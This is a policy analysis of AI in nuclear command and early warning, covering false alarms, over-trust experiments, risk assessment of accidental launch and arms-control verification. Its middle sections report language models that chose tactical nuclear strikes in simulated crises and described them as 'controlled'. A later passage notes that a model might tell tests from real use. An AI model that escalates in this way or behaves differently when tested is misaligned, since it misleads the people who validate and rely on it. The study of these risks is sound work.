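| June 1980, US warning computers | Incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing | Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked, then stood down | The sensors showed nothing, and displays at different command posts disagreed |
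| September 1983, Soviet warning centre | Five US intercontinental missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack | No second sensor yet, only his own knowledge of the system and of US strategy |

The causes were mundane. The Greenland radar, which had only just entered service, had detected the rising moon. In 1979 data from a simulated attack, meant for training, reached the live displays. In 1980 a faulty computer chip put false numbers into routine messages about how many missiles the sensors had detected. The Soviet system in 1983 had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles, according to Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*

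In 1979 and 1980 the fault was between the sensors and the screens. The satellites and radars were working, and officers could ask their operators what the sensors showed. The officers' scepticism mattered, but they could act on it quickly because the fault had not affected this second source of evidence.

Petrov had less information. A ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so for several minutes the Soviet radars could neither confirm nor refute the report. Messmer explains that Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and knew the warning system was new and relatively untested. This is the clearest case of human judgement supplying something the sensors could not. His judgement was still partly a guess, because a real attack could begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

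Petrov also had no launch authority. His job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way, and they might have doubted the warning too, so nobody can know what would have happened if he had passed it on. The US–China pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a state could replace an officer in his position with software without breaking it. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) proposes a rule that would keep a person in that role, under which states would separate early-warning systems from those that authorise nuclear use and require a person to translate the output of one into input for the other.

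### The alarms nobody can study

The known false alarms all ended safely, but the record could look the same whatever the true chance of failure was. A false alarm that led to a large nuclear war might have left no historians to record it.

Four cases would be too few even without this problem. If people failed to recognise one serious false alarm in ten, they would still recognise four in a row about two-thirds of the time. The record is also incomplete, and the gaps could favour either side. Officers may have dismissed many other alarms so easily that nobody wrote about them, and the public knows almost nothing about alarms in China, India or Pakistan.

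A safe outcome also does not show that the human check caused it. None of the three American alarms came during a direct military confrontation with the Soviet Union, and officers might have found the same displays more convincing during one.

Accidents with conventional weapons are more informative because people survive to investigate them. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft although human operators were in the loop. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace two of these accidents, which killed three people, to an error in an automated aid and an established habit of relying on the automated settings.

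A person can also overrule a machine when the machine is right. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Experiments on over-trust

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice on a simple military task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (the five recognised nuclear-weapon states plus Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden). Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by their visible features and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

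After most answers, participants received a recommendation, were told it came from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the trials with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Other effects were small. Harder images raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by 1.7 points.

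These figures count all switches equally, whether someone abandoned a right answer because of bad advice or corrected a mistake because of good advice, so they are not error rates. When both advisers were described as well tested, participants switched more often on the human's advice than on the AI's, so some of the switching is deference to advice in general.

For the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 future officers, cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier trials, where anyone could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right.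 For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested, while the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Military training may therefore help people decide when to trust a machine, but this isn't proven, because the cadets did the task three years after the public, when AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets still followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, even though the right answer was in front of them.

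Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they treat as distrust of algorithms. But that figure probably includes many people who were already right and had nothing to change. The researchers say they analysed only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, yet they count 516 trials, about as many as there would be without that limit. The 236 cadets each had five easier trials, 44 per cent of them with AI advice, which makes about 519.

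Two literature reviews that Kahn and colleagues cite matter more for nuclear warning. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators of a warning system with a long record of accuracy may therefore be the least prepared for a mistake. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review found that the best remedies make people verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so an AI that explains its warnings is not necessarily safer.

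It is unclear how far these experiments apply to a nuclear decision, in which a leader would face far higher stakes and have advisers present but no reference guide. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people became warier of algorithms as the stakes rose, and players in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise trusted human advice more than machine advice. Stress and a short deadline could instead make a leader more likely to rely on the machine. The experiments show that some people accept wrong advice they could have checked, but not how likely a President would be to do so.

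### Language models in simulated crises

Over-trust is more dangerous if the advice favours escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which could differ from the intention it had announced.

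Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly made some moves more escalatory to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. The result is still a warning for anyone testing nuclear decision-support software, whose users may have only minutes to decide. In one game GPT-5.2 described several nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets", which a leader skimming a summary could easily mistake for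 a cautious option.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight American and Chinese models answered every version of each scenario five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers.

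That is far less nuclear use than in Payne's games. The models were mostly different versions, but the design probably explains much of the gap, since Payne's games had an opponent, a winner and tension that built up over many turns. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation of a 14-day crisis in which every model escalated at first and none followed a predictable pattern. How often a model recommends nuclear weapons seems to depend heavily on how researchers design the test.

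The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found is more worrying for decision support than the averages, because a leader who sees one confident recommendation would not know that asking again might produce a different one. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers also varied with the country being advised. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the recommendations to North Korea and 10 per cent of those to the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real doctrine.

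Neither study measures how a human advised by a model would act. Payne's models made the decisions themselves, and nobody acted on the models' answers in the benchmark. A real leader could reject an extreme recommendation, or could choose a dangerous option because it looked moderate beside a worse one. To measure the effect of advice, researchers would have to put comparable groups of officials through the same simulated crisis, some with a model's advice and some without. The benchmark also includes no human answers, so it cannot show whether the models are more escalatory than officials. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. But that wargame had no nuclear options, and it compared the models with the experts without testing how a model's advice would change the experts' decisions.

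### When human review helps

In 1979, the officers could compare the display with the sensors behind it, but AI could make that impossible. The software the Pentagon sought in 2026, for instance, is meant to merge several kinds of data into a single picture. If a warning officer saw only that picture and a confidence score, the display might still show an attack, with only slightly lower confidence, when two sensors disagreed. A state can avoid this by keeping the separate readings available through channels that bypass the software.

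The order in which people see the evidence may also matter. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that a machine's advice can anchor people, so that their later judgements stay close to it. Participants in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Officers who see the AI's assessment first may therefore be easier to mislead than those experiments suggest.

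Messmer hopes that faster analysis in early warning could give leaders longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system can make a rare mistake, so people must check any report of an attack, and checking an opaque system takes time. If an AI reports an attack two minutes earlier than the present system but officers need three extra minutes to check it, the leader has one minute less to decide. Amoroso and colleagues give no measurements, and a well-designed alert might be quick to check. But software cannot enable a radar to detect a missile that is still below the horizon, which limits how much time faster analysis can save.

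An officer may also have little experience to judge the software by. Messmer points out that there is little data on nuclear crises for training a model. The Arms Control Association adds that a warning system trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. Such a system could pass every peacetime test and still fail in an unusual crisis.

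Organisations can also weaken a human check that their rules formally require. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports, based on anonymous sources, that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target that software had marked in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. In either case, the value of the human check depended on what superiors expected. An officer who overrides a machine also answers personally for a mistake, while one who follows it can blame the machine. Petrov's superiors officially reprimanded him for not following protocol. A state that wants officers to question warnings would have to protect those who do.

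Leaders also need to know when AI has shaped the advice they receive. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, because leaders may not have time to find out during a real crisis.

Human review is therefore a safeguard when people have independent evidence and time to use it, although we cannot tell from the historical record how often it would fail. Relying on a leader who has only an AI's summary and a few minutes has much less support. Petrov's case shows that a person can reject a false warning without a second sensor, but he knew his system's weaknesses and had a reason to doubt the warning. An AI's summary could leave out both the weaknesses and the reason for doubt. Requiring a human decision would still make a person responsible for the launch, which is why Vaddi wants such a rule, but it would protect only weakly against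 a convincing error.

A commitment could reflect this by requiring the decision-maker to see evidence from at least two sources that do not depend on the same software before deciding. The requirement would apply to systems with or without AI. States with very short warning times would find it hardest to meet. If Pakistan has only 30 to 45 seconds to judge an incoming missile, nobody there could compare two sources before it landed. Pakistan could comply only by waiting until after the impact, which it is unlikely to accept unless it is confident that its leaders and weapons would survive.

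## Whether the risk of accidental launch can be measured

A state that promised to keep the risk of accidental launch below a numerical limit would have to estimate how well a person checking warnings guards against it, which is unknown. Saltini and Pan propose making this estimate through probabilistic risk assessment, the method that reactor regulators adopted after 1975. The arithmetic is simple, but finding the numbers to use is much harder because the proposed limit of 1 in 10,000,000 a year is far below anything that tests or history can confirm.

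### Adding up the ways an accident could happen

The calculation starts from initiating events, the faults that could begin an accident. The yearly risk R is:

R = Σ (fᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × pᵢ₃ × …)

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of initiating event i, pᵢ₁ is the probability that the first safeguard fails once that event has happened, and pᵢ₂ is the probability that the second fails once the first has failed. The analyst multiplies these three numbers for each initiating event and adds up the results (Σ). Strictly, R is a frequency, but at values this small it nearly equals the probability of an accident within the year.

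An event tree shows one of these multiplications as a series of branches. Saltini and Pan describe in words an event tree in which a model generates false threat data. The version below adds invented numbers.

| Step | Chance of failure | How often a false report gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces a false attack report | – | 0.1 a year (once in 10 years) |
| Other sensors fail to correct it | 0.01 | Once in 1,000 years |
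| Operators miss it | 0.1 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Leaders act on it | 0.01 | Once in 1,000,000 years |

The result is 1 in 1,000,000 a year, ten times the proposed limit of 1 in 10,000,000. It covers only one sequence of events, whereas the limit applies to the total across all sequences. If analysts found 20 equally likely sequences, each would have to stay below 1 in 200,000,000 a year.

Because the terms multiply, a tenfold improvement in any of them would bring this sequence down to the limit, whether the AI makes fewer false reports or leaders become less likely to act on them. Engineers can count false reports, but nobody can tell a leader who would act on one false warning in 100 from one who would act on one in 1,000.

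### Safeguards that fail together

The figure of 0.1 for the operators is plausible only if they can check the AI's report against another source. Suppose the state gives them only the AI feed that produced the error, and the chance that they miss it rises to 0.8. The risk becomes 8 in 1,000,000 a year, eight times as high as before and 80 times the limit. The risk rises because the operators have lost their independent source, even though the AI's error rate and their training haven't changed.

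Engineers call this a common-cause failure, since one fault defeats several safeguards. The risk can be much higher if the AI also merges the other sensors' data and leaders see only its summary. If the other sensors then correct only half of the AI's false reports, and leaders act on one false report in ten, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.004 a year, or one accident in 250 years. An analyst who tested each safeguard separately and multiplied the results would still report one in a million.

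*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines the practice of having separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that their faults will differ. Experiments found that this makes a system more reliable, but by much less than if the versions failed independently, because different teams make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for any program.

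The second effect can be strong. In an invented example, one warning in 100 is hard to classify, and each of two programs gets a random half of the hard ones wrong and all the others right. Each program fails on one warning in 200, so if the failures were independent, both would fail on one in 40,000. Instead, both fail on one in 400, a hundred times as often. Two AI models trained on similar records of missile launches would probably find the same cases hard.

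*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators, warns of common-cause failure where companies install the same AI system at several reactors. A government would run a similar risk if it used the same model in its warning centre, its intelligence agency and the leader's briefing. The regulators favour the simplest technology that will do the job, partly because engineers can analyse how it fails. They add that the consequences of failure may sometimes be so severe that using AI at all would be very hard to justify.

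### How much testing could prove

The most direct way to check a calculated risk is to run the system and count the accidents. If accidents happen at random with a constant yearly rate r, the chance of having none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. After T years without an accident, an observer can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/T.

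To show this way that its rate of accidental launch is below 1 in 10,000,000 a year, a state would need to run its system for about 30 million years without an accident. Nine states together would need more than three million years. The world has gone about 80 years without an accidental launch, which shows only that the worldwide rate is below about 4 per cent a year. Combining the records of all nine states gives roughly 500 system-years (a system-year is one national system running for one year) and a limit of 0.6 per cent a year for each system, but this treats the bomber forces of the 1950s and the missile forces of today as the same system.

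Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with a different argument. They show that an observer who starts with no opinion, and sees a program run for a certain time without failing, should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing. Expecting a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing, unless the observer had good reasons to trust the program beforehand. A developer's good record is a weak reason, because even if a method of writing software has met its target ten times out of ten, the same reasoning leaves a chance of about 8 per cent that the next product will miss it.

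Their benchmark was civil aviation, which required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. The limit for accidental launch is equivalent to one in about 88 billion hours, which is almost 90 times as strict, although it applies to a whole command system, including its people. Aviation authorities concluded in their guidance that no available method could prove such a figure for software with enough confidence, so they relied on good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the authorities were in effect demanding a very low failure rate and then certifying the aircraft by a different method that was insufficient.

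More testing also brings diminishing returns, because testers find the frequent faults first and the rare ones remain. In test data from one command-and-control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of running.

An event tree avoids part of this problem by splitting one tiny probability into several larger ones. To show with 95 per cent confidence that other sensors miss no more than one false report in 100, testers need about 300 realistic trials without a miss, which a simulator could run quickly. Littlewood and Strigini later accepted, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test itself is sound, for example whether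 it marks the right answers as right. Even 300 trials are impossible for the last branch of the tree, because no government can put its leader through 300 false alarms that the leader believes.

Regulators have sometimes limited how reliable a designer may claim a system to be. Draft British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini later stressed that they had never proposed one ceiling for all systems, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They also found that requirements had grown stricter faster than the means of checking them had improved. For example, the protection system of a planned British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed at an earlier plant.

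All this concerns ordinary software. For AI, the three regulators' paper says that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component", as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, is less pessimistic about narrow machine learning, which can give the same output whenever it receives the same input. If engineers confine such a program to limited inputs and outputs, they can test it for that use. He distinguishes these programs from language models, whose developers may speak of correct answers 94 per cent of the time, while control of a nuclear plant requires failure rates of around one in a million.

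### Published estimates of inadvertent war

Researchers have tried to estimate the risk from public information. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) studies the case in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that the other has attacked and launches in what it believes is retaliation. The paper calls such a launch inadvertent and distinguishes it from accidental and unauthorised launches.

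Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, which works backwards from the disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. In the American system, a sign of attack from one kind of sensor leads to a first conference of officers. Confirmation from a second kind of sensor leads to a second conference, and a threat that is convincing enough leads to a third, which includes the President. Public records for 1977 to 1983 show between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences a year, and either zero or two second-stage conferences a year. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian system works in roughly the same way.

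The last step was the hardest to estimate, because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm and few have had to consider it. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case, in 1995, when Russian warning systems mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile. Their statistical method starts by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the record. With one case and no launch, it gives an average probability of one in three. The invented tree above used one in 100, and the historical record can't show which is closer to the truth. The researchers say their method is better at giving a range than a best estimate.

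They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for each uncertain quantity, and their preprint gives these yearly probabilities.

| Assumption | Mean | Median | Range of the middle 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm in calm periods or crises | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| Leaders might do so only in crises | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times the bottom. Even the lowest figure in the table, 1 in 100,000 a year, is 50 times the combined risk of two states each exactly at Saltini and Pan's limit. Either the two largest nuclear powers would have to change their forces drastically to comply, or the model greatly overstates the danger, and nobody can tell from public evidence which is true.

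Barrett and colleagues suspect that their estimate may be too high because they took the likelihood of a crisis mostly from the Cold War, or too low because they left out many ways in which the systems could fail. The historical record provides only a weak check. They counted 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war since the systems they modelled came into use, which is long enough to cast doubt only on estimates above about 8 per cent a year.

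Martin Hellman of Stanford University puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, within a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent. His estimate is close to the figures in the table but supports them less than it appears to, because it covers war from any cause and because Barrett and colleagues relied on his work for the frequency of crises.

### Whether a state can show "no increase"

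A promise that AI will not increase the risk of accidental launch requires only a comparison, but that comparison needs an agreed baseline. RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

The old records make a poor baseline. The number of first-stage conferences varied almost sixfold within seven years, so a government that used the worst year as its baseline could allow far more false alarms than usual and still claim no increase. NORAD, the US–Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, stopped releasing the figures in the mid-1980s.

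Second-stage conferences are more serious but too rare to compare. There were six in those seven years. If a new system produced three in the next seven, that would be weak evidence of improvement, although its designers would probably claim to have halved the risk. A difference at least that favourable would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the new system were no better than the old.

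Littlewood and Strigini used an alarm system to show why even a promise not to make a risk worse is often ambiguous. A new alarm may give fewer false warnings but miss more real dangers, and its effect also depends on the display and the operators' training. They thought the comparison would be relatively easy only if the new alarm copied the old one almost perfectly. AI that takes over a radar filter's job might come close to meeting this condition, but AI that recommends a response to an attack cannot, because it has no predecessor to copy.

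With uncertainty this wide, whether a use of AI complies depends on who bears the burden of proof. Hardly any use in early warning would pass if the state had to show that AI had not increased the risk, but nearly all would pass if other states had to show that it had, particularly since they cannot see the data. A commitment that specified only "no increase" would not settle who bears the burden, and each government would choose the interpretation that suited it.

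Drafters could make the commitment workable by narrowing it. A state could run new warning software alongside the old on the same live sensor data, without letting the new version raise alerts, and compare how often each one reports a false launch or misses a real one over an agreed period. This would provide a baseline for one function, but it would not show whether officers became less careful once they relied on the new software.

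British safety law does not rely on a baseline. It requires an operator to reduce risk until further measures would be grossly out of proportion to their benefit (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025, *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*). The operator must provide evidence that it has done this but need not calculate the risk. Regulators normally add numerical targets, because a risk can be as low as practicable and still be high. A state could apply the same test to its warning system, though it would judge for itself what was practicable.

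### Where the calculation breaks down

Deliberate deception is difficult to fit into the formula. Barrett and colleagues treated false alarms as random events that occur independently at a constant average rate. That assumption fails for data planted by an intruder, so a figure of 0.01 for random faults would be far too low. Past frequency is also a poor guide, since intruders will repeat a method that works. Analysts can use game theory or other models of an opponent's choices, but they would have to judge the opponent's intentions and capabilities. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes these as difficult to assess.

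Crises change several terms of the formula. According to Barrett and colleagues, a report from one kind of sensor could be enough for a high-confidence warning during a crisis, and officers could treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. The correction by other sensors, assumed to happen in 99 cases out of 100 in the invented tree, might not happen at all. Crises account for about half of the risk in the researchers' main result, although the two countries would spend less than 0.2 per cent of the time in one, given the researchers' assumptions about how often crises occur and how long they last. An average day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day, and reliability data from quiet years are a poor guide to the risk during a crisis.

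A reliable analysis also needs an "in principle complete" description of the routes to an accident, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), from the second phase of the same study. Leaving out a route always makes the total too low, and because the proposed limit is so low, even a small omission matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysts have overlooked a route with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. That possibility adds 1 in 1,000,000 to the expected yearly risk, which is ten times the limit, however accurate the rest of the calculation is.

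American nuclear forces have continued to have unexpected incidents. Barrett and colleagues cite the unintended flight of six nuclear-armed cruise missiles in 2007 and a 45-minute loss of communication with 50 land-based missiles in 2010. Some accidents happen without any part breaking, so an analyst who listed only equipment failures would miss them. Mascherona and colleagues list ways in which the handover between AI and a person can go wrong, such as a machine that signals for help too late or a person who takes over without understanding the situation. At an Arkansas reactor in 2010, an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control let the power rise rapidly within about 40 seconds.

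AI models change more often than radars do, and each change weakens the existing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the harm, and that only a long run without failure can restore confidence. If a state replaced its model every year, it would never have more than a year's experience with the version in use. By the 3/T rule, after a year without failure the state could conclude only that the failure rate is below three failures a year. The state could stop changing the model instead, but it would become less suitable as rivals introduced new missiles.

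Test results also carry over to real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. A language model that could distinguish tests from real use would break that assumption, and more tests of the same kind would not help. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because exercise messages may contain labels, tidy data or familiar scenarios that a real crisis lacks, and the model's output may depend on them. Testers could reduce the problem by replaying real sensor data in exactly the format the system normally receives. But they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they would still depend on a simulation for the most important case.

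### Ranking designs without trusting the total

Supporters of risk assessment can reply that a government can make its system safer without a reliable estimate of the overall risk. The National Academies accept much of the criticism. They found little direct evidence about nuclear war and thought it unclear how useful an overall estimate would be for policy. They still considered risk analysis valuable for narrower questions, such as how much different investments or design changes would reduce a risk.

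The invented event tree shows why comparisons are easier. Giving operators their own sensor readings instead of the AI's feed reduces the risk eightfold, while halving the AI's false reports reduces it only twofold. These ratios are the same whether leaders would act on one false warning in 100 or one in three, because that unknown probability multiplies the risk of every design and cancels out when designs are compared. A government could therefore learn that a separate display reduces risk more than a better model does, without knowing how dangerous its system is. The probability no longer cancels out if the design also changes how likely leaders are to act, for instance by giving them a more persuasive summary.

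Barrett and colleagues used their model to compare two measures. Without either measure, the median risk was 0.009 a year, or 0.003 if leaders might launch only in crises. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the risk would fall to 0.003 or 0.0003, respectively. If both kept their forces at lower alert half of the time, it would fall to 0.005 or 0.001. Moving the submarines would reduce the risk more under both assumptions, even though the starting figures differ threefold.

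Such rankings still depend on the model behind them. Barrett and colleagues assumed that each side would believe the other had moved its submarines, and that forces at lower alert would never launch on a false alarm. In their model, reducing the number of false alarms also did not reduce the risk in proportion. With fewer past alarms, there was less evidence that alarms usually stop before they reach a leader, so the model assigned a higher probability to an alarm reaching one. A ministry unaware of this might conclude from the output that better sensors were hardly worth buying.

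Some engineers oppose assigning probabilities to design faults because they think the practice tempts people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini take this objection seriously but defend the practice, since a probabilistic argument can also show how little reason there is for confidence. Their defence is strongest when no approval depends on the result. A government may adjust its assumptions to meet a required limit, but it has no reason to do so if it only wants to find its weakest safeguard.

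A commitment could use the method without setting a figure for the total risk. States could promise to analyse their systems for common-cause failures before adding AI, and to cap the reliability they claim for it, as the British guidance did for software. For example, if states had to assume that an AI component fails at least once in 100 demands, a state that wanted a much lower risk would have to get it from independent sensors and people. States could also limit false attack reports, which are frequent enough to count at the early stages of warning. No test can measure the chance that such a report leads to a launch, so states would have to address that risk through rules about the safeguards themselves.

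## How compliance could be verified

A state that accepted rules on its safeguards would want to know whether its rivals followed theirs. American and Soviet inspectors could check compliance with missile limits largely by counting. AI inside a nuclear command system is much harder to check, and the difficulty depends on what the states have promised.

### What inspectors could count

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. On 1 July 1988 an American team landed in Moscow and told its escorts that it would inspect Rechitsa, a missile base in present-day Belarus. A Soviet team arrived at an air force base in California the same day. Rose Gottemoeller, who later led the American negotiators of New START, describes these first visits in *New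 START*, an article she wrote while the Senate was considering that treaty.

Each government declared where its missiles and launchers were, and the other's inspectors visited those sites to check. In this first round, according to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams made 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31, and together they recorded 7,681 items. Each side then kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. Each side could also make short-notice inspections, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, according to a fact sheet from the State Department's International Information Programs.

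The two sides made 1,391 inspections under the INF Treaty before inspections ended in 2001, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001). The United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Inspectors also needed a measurement to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, because the two looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons coming from their warheads.

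New START went further and let inspectors count the warheads on an individual missile. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. A visit to a missile base followed this sequence:

1. Within four hours of landing, the team named the base it wanted to see.
2. Within another hour, the host had to stop moving missiles and launchers off the base.
3. The host told the team how many warheads each deployed missile there carried.
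4. The team chose one missile.
5. The host put covers over the objects on its front section, and the team counted them.
6. If the host said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the team could check this with a radiation detector.

Under New START, covers over the warheads let inspectors confirm how many there were without seeing how they were built. Every missile had its own code, and the country that owned it had to report when it moved. By 2020 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

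The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that most of the evidence still came from each country's own satellites and other intelligence, while inspections confirmed what the other side had declared. The two sources worked together. For example, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the Votkinsk plant so that the United States could watch for it by satellite. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes this notice as the replacement for permanent monitors.

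A few inspections could deter cheating because the inspectors chose which missiles to examine. If a state secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles and inspectors examined ten missiles a year at random, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and an 88 per cent chance within two years.

None of this is operating today. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) says Russia has failed to facilitate them since 2022 and does not certify that Russia was complying. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and China has rebuffed American calls to join a new one. States therefore could not extend an existing inspection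 system to cover AI, and most nuclear-armed states were never part of one.

### Why AI in NC3 is harder to inspect

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, note that older verification methods all relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Some researchers study what the internal parts of a neural network do, but Fujimoto and Benz consider these methods too immature to produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive.

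Software is also easy to change. In their CNAS study of arms control, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth note that if a permitted system differs from a banned one only in its software, a state could install an update after inspectors leave. It could update many machines quickly, whereas building missiles takes time and leaves traces. A state could also keep one copy of a program for inspectors and run another elsewhere.

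Random checks also lose much of their value, because a single program able to launch missiles by itself would be a serious violation, whereas one extra warhead would hardly have changed the balance between the two countries. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the American command system comprises 250 separate systems. If one of them contained a banned program and inspectors examined 18 at random each year, they would have a 7 per cent chance of examining that system in any given year, and even then they might not recognise the program.

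Secrecy is probably the greater obstacle. Knowing how many warheads a missile carries does not help an enemy disable it, but knowing which relay carries a launch order after the others have failed, or what false data a warning program accepts, would help a great deal. A government that disclosed such details to prove its system was safe could make the system less safe or its threat to retaliate less believable.

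States insisted on limits even to missile inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, let a party suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces. Governments would probably want a similar exception for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The checks would then stop in a crisis, when a false warning is most dangerous.

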